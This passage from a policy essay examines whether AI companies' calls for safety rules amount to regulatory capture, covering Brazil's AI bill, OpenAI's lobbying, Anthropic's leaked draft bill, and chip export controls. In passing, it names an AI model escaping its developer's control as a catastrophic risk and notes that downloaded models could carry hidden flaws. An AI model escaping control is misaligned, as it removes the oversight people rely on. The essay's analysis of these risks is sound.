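The bill has been in the Chamber since the Senate passed it. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote because the text was still being prepared and had to be discussed with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A week later, Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, wanted Congress to prioritize a separate bill with incentives for data centers.

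By August Ribeiro was campaigning for the October elections and still in charge of the AI bill. *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (PB Agora, 2026) quotes him as saying that Brazil can't miss its opportunity in the new digital economy. The delay benefits the companies that oppose the bill, but an election year and a disagreement between the two houses would explain it even without the companies' influence. Any changes the Chamber makes will go back to the Senate for another vote, so opponents of the authors' rights chapter will have another chance to remove it.

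## The same charge against AI companies that ask for safety rules

Companies that ask for safety rules, like companies that fight rules in the name of the poor, face the suspicion that they are protecting their profits. Their critics say that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other leading companies in rich countries talk about danger because they want laws that smaller rivals, developers of open-weight models and companies in poorer countries can't satisfy. If the critics are right, the safety agenda is partly a commercial strategy, and the objection that it is a rich-country agenda is stronger than most of the ministers who raise it have claimed.

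### Who makes the charge

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Two months later, a group of researchers that included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed safety standards for frontier AI and raised the possibility of licences. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches programmers to build AI, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that such proposals would close the frontier to everyone outside a small number of companies, "whose dominance will be enshrined". He also feared that a rule meant to prevent one catastrophe could cause another, because if people get most of their information through one company's secret model, that company can shape what they believe.

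That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI lab Google Brain, said that some large companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. The technology newsletter Platformer answered in *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during the Bletchley summit, that not every safety rule is capture and that challengers were asking for government action too.

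The Trump administration took up the charge in 2025. *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect* (Harrison, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance telling the Paris summit that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. In October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". China's foreign ministry also used the word "fear-mongering" in its response to Amodei's pacing essay in September 2026.

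Most of these accusers had something to gain. LeCun's employer was giving its models away, Harrison wrote for a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, and the Chinese government wants American chips. Ministers from developing countries have usually been more careful. Pakistan's Ishaq Dar refused to let a few companies decide the pace of AI, but he accepted that the danger was real.

### Two ways to profit from safety

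"Regulatory capture" can mean two things here. A company might want strict rules that its rivals can't afford to follow, or it might advertise its own safety work so that legislators see less need for strict rules. Political critics who accuse the companies of capture mostly mean the first, while scholars have described both.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf discusses the danger to competitors in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), which Longterm Wiki summarizes. He defines capture as powerful organizations using regulations "to unjustly enrich themselves". He argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, describes the harms captured rules would do, and criticizes existing proposals for preventing them. His argument is a reason to inspect every safety rule closely, but it doesn't show whether a particular rule is captured.

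In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson explains how regulatory capture might happen without bribery or bad faith. In his account, legislators who know little about the technology have to rely on advice from companies that understand it. The companies recommend their own internal practices as the standard, and competitors that work differently struggle to comply. For example, developers of open models couldn't meet a duty to monitor how customers use their models.

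Dickinson would leave AI mostly to general law, such as liability for negligence and fraud. That has the same drawback as Javier Milei's plan for Argentina, since courts usually act after the harm is done.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, study how safety work can help a company escape regulation. They borrow a framework that the law professor Tim Wu developed in 2003 to explain file-sharing networks such as Napster. Wu distinguished avoidance, in which people design technology so that a law is hard to apply to it, from change, in which they seek a more favorable law, mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge add that technology can also be used to change the law. They compare how companies describe six technical practices with how each practice affects the companies' legal position.

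Synthetic data is one of their examples of avoidance. A company generates artificial records that resemble real people's and presents them as good for privacy. It can then argue that privacy law doesn't apply, because the records don't describe real people. The data may protect people, but the company still avoids having to ask for their consent.

Their most relevant example of change is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies say these tests are rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, which supports the idea that voluntary safety frameworks are sufficient. But they also say the science of testing is too young to write into law. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science was "nascent", and Amodei told California in 2024 that this was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then fund more research on testing,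 which makes the voluntary system look more scientific and gives legislators a reason to wait.

The companies' two statements about testing can both be true, because a test may be good enough to make a cautious company stop but too crude to justify a fine. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless. They rely on public statements, so they can show how a practice benefits a company but not why its executives adopted it. They also criticize companies that promote open models. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions in California's SB 1047.

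State legislation since then gives their argument some support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strongest bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. So companies' voluntary frameworks did lead to binding rules, but those rules required little that the leading companies weren't already doing.

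### What OpenAI asked for in private and in public

OpenAI and Anthropic often appear together in this charge, but they have lobbied differently.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Asked for changes, got many of them, then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed |
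| California's SB 53, 2025 | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Endorsed it before the legislature passed it |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Asked for it in 2025 | Opposed it unless Congress passes a strong law of its own |

The best evidence of private lobbying by OpenAI concerns the EU's AI Act. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world and calling for AI regulation, Time magazine published documents it had obtained from the European Commission. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI had argued that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". It wanted the law's heaviest duties to fall on risky uses of a model rather than on every general-purpose model. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave general-purpose models a separate, lighter set of duties.

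OpenAI's argument was reasonable, since the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. Accepting it would also have moved the cost of compliance from OpenAI to its customers, including small ones. Meanwhile, Altman had been asking Congress to license models like his. That May, he told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

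OpenAI's later conduct on licensing fits the hope for weak rules much better than a plan to shut out rivals, because a company that wanted licences as a barrier against competitors would have kept asking for them. It opposed SB 1047 on the ground that Congress should regulate frontier AI. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that large parts of the industry fought the bill fiercely although it covered only a narrow class of models. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its own federal proposal, which asked for a voluntary partnership and relief from state laws. Two months later Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

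This record counts against OpenAI on both the concession test and the consistency test. OpenAI had objected to SB 1047 because a state was making the rules, but when it could suggest federal rules, it suggested voluntary ones. Altman may have changed his mind, and the government had certainly changed, but both changes reduced OpenAI's obligations.

The March 2025 proposal also contains the best evidence that an incumbent has used safety against a rival. As Dickinson notes, OpenAI described DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and recommended a ban on its models. The ban would have applied in the United States and the rich allies that the Biden administration's chip rule had placed in its top tier. OpenAI's reason was security, in particular that Chinese law can force DeepSeek to hand over user data. That is a serious risk for people who use DeepSeek's app, which sends their data to China. Someone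 who downloads the model and runs it on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing. A ban on the app would have dealt with that risk, while a ban on the models would also have removed a free competitor. (OpenAI raised other risks too, and a downloaded model could contain hidden flaws.)

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic has asked for binding rules more consistently than OpenAI, so the bill it drafted for Congress is a harder test of its sincerity. Its public position is that Congress should not override state AI laws unless it passes a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, a June 2026 Reuters report in the Miami Herald. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of the bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices.

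The draft would have required outside evaluators to assess frontier developers and tell the Commerce Department about any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 defines, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

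*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a stronger bill that members of both parties had introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The draft told the court to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but didn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft would also have overridden California's SB 53 and similar state laws, without ever letting the Commerce Department set its own standards. But Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security and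 on AI that automates AI research.

These clauses would be a poor barrier to competition, because a smaller rival could hire a cheap evaluator as easily as Anthropic could. The draft fits Yew and Judge's account much better, since it would have turned a safety practice that companies already follow into the national rule and removed the states' power to demand more.

Hashim offers a less commercial motive, that Anthropic was protecting itself from a hostile government. The Trump administration had already embargoed its models once, so Anthropic had good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department, as would any company that a government dislikes. But a bill written for that reason can still be a bad safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that when the possible harm is irreversible, the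 government should block the model first and argue in court afterwards.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes at length. He wrote that the draft put a framework Anthropic had published months earlier into legal language. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", as Hashim reports, and promised to revise it. He also wrote that the company had copied a threshold from Californian law to decide when a model should be blocked, and that it was probably time to reconsider that threshold. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei says that some congressional offices had requested the text, that he hadn't read it, and that his team had gone beyond its task.

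The leak is less damaging than the tobacco companies' letters, in which executives privately planned the opposite of what they told the public. Anthropic privately asked Congress for the same kind of law it wanted in public, but a weaker version than its speeches had led safety advocates to expect. Its promise to revise the draft allows a concession test. Amodei's explanation that the staff made a mistake will look credible if the new text has licensed evaluators and a workable power to block models. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that he again asked Congress to adopt his proposals for all frontier companies, and that they had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

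### Sacrifices, money and consent

Anthropic has given up more than OpenAI for its stated cause, though none of its sacrifices is free of self-interest. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, and one of its executives put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The ban also kept its model, Claude, away from competitors that might learn from it. Anthropic's pacing proposal is a weaker sign of sacrifice, because Amodei wants companies to slow down together, which would hurt each of them much less than slowing down alone. OpenAI endorsed a slower pace in September, but only on social media, which required no sacrifice.

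Both companies have links to political money. *The AI Safety Racket Goes Full Tammany Hall*, an anonymous and very hostile post, reports that Anthropic put $20 million into Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules. The group was spending $450,000 to support the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's law on frontier AI. A rival committee, Leading the Future, had spent $1.1 million on advertisements against him. Its large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Anthropic's money therefore went toward electing people who would regulate it. That is unusual for lobbying, although a company might also do this to get a friendly regulator instead of an unfriendly one.

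The free-market R Street Institute goes further, calling AI safety advocates the "Baptists" of Bruce Yandle's theory, people whose moral case helps companies that profit from regulation. Companies do fund some of the research behind that case. Yew and Judge point to the AI Safety Fund, which uses money from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to give grants to independent researchers. But the advocates don't act as if companies control them. They objected to Anthropic's bill as soon as they saw it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry", and Bores criticized it too, after a group with money from Anthropic had supported his campaign.

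It is easier to show that the public consents to regulation than to these companies' version of it. Longterm Wiki puts support for AI regulation at 62 to 79% in surveys, and Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing. But Anthropic showed its draft to a few congressional offices, so people in Nairobi and most Americans had no chance to agree to it.

### Whom the companies' rules would burden

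The frontier rules that these companies support would apply to the companies themselves. Both exceed SB 53's revenue threshold, so its heaviest duties fall on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten American firms that build frontier AI, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal also exempted companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold. The charge that frontier safety laws are designed to keep out a start-up in Lagos is therefore wrong, or at least premature, though a fixed threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper.

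Harm to open-weight models is a more realistic worry. In his reply to critics, Cimino said states should keep a role in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. If a state required developers to be able to shut down every copy, Anthropic and other developers of closed models could comply, but developers of open-weight models could not. SB 1047's sponsor eventually limited that bill's shutdown requirement to copies the developer controls.

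The charge is strongest on chips. In 2025 Anthropic supported the Biden administration's diffusion framework and asked the Commerce Department to lower the number of chips that a small buyer could import outside the national caps, because smugglers could use that allowance to supply China. It also asked for easier access for countries that signed security agreements with Washington. Smuggling was a real problem, as the Megaspeed allegations later suggested. But a university in Ghana cannot negotiate such an agreement, and a lower allowance would have made chips harder for buyers like that to get while protecting the American lead that Anthropic benefits from. A company executive could sincerely believe the security argument and still overlook the harm to those buyers.

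### When both charges are partly true

A rule can be necessary even if it benefits its backers. Airlines gain from safety regulation because people won't board planes they expect to crash, and passengers gain even more. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, use game theory to show that the same is possible for AI. In their model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system, another adapts it for a particular use, and each decides how much to invest in safety and performance. Well-designed rules raise safety and leave both companies better off. So a law that Anthropic would profit from isn't necessarily bad.

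Their model also shows how a badly designed rule can reduce total safety. If a minimum safety requirement falls on the adapter, the builder can invest less and rely on the adapter to make up the difference. This result is theoretical, and nobody has measured how large the effect is in practice. But most developers in poor countries are adapters. A law that made a Kenyan clinic's programmers responsible for a model's safety while asking little of the American company that trained it could be unfair to the programmers and less safe for the clinic's patients. OpenAI's request in Brussels to regulate uses rather than models was a step toward that kind of law.

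An objection can likewise be both self-serving and accurate. Meta opposed SB 1047 to protect its freedom to publish models, but Kenyan developers would still lose something if nobody published them. China objects to chip controls because they hold back Chinese companies, but the controls also raise costs for buyers in Indonesia. Knowing a speaker's interest mainly helps predict what the speaker will leave out. Anthropic has said little about how chip controls affect countries other than China, and Meta has said little about the victims of fraud committed with open models.

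A legislator can go through a proposal clause by clause and ask whether each protection would still work without the part that benefits its backer. Anthropic's draft could be changed so that the Commerce Department assigns the evaluators and charges developers a fee. That would make the tests more trustworthy, and Anthropic would lose only its choice of evaluator. A rule against chip smuggling could require small buyers to register without cutting their allowance. The backer's motives matter much less if it accepts such a change, but if it withdraws its support, it probably wanted the part that was removed.

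This method depends on somebody noticing the problem. Companies are good at finding the clauses that help their rivals, so Meta will look for traps in a bill Anthropic wrote, and Anthropic for loopholes in exceptions Meta requested. Neither has much reason to check how a law would affect a hospital in Malawi.
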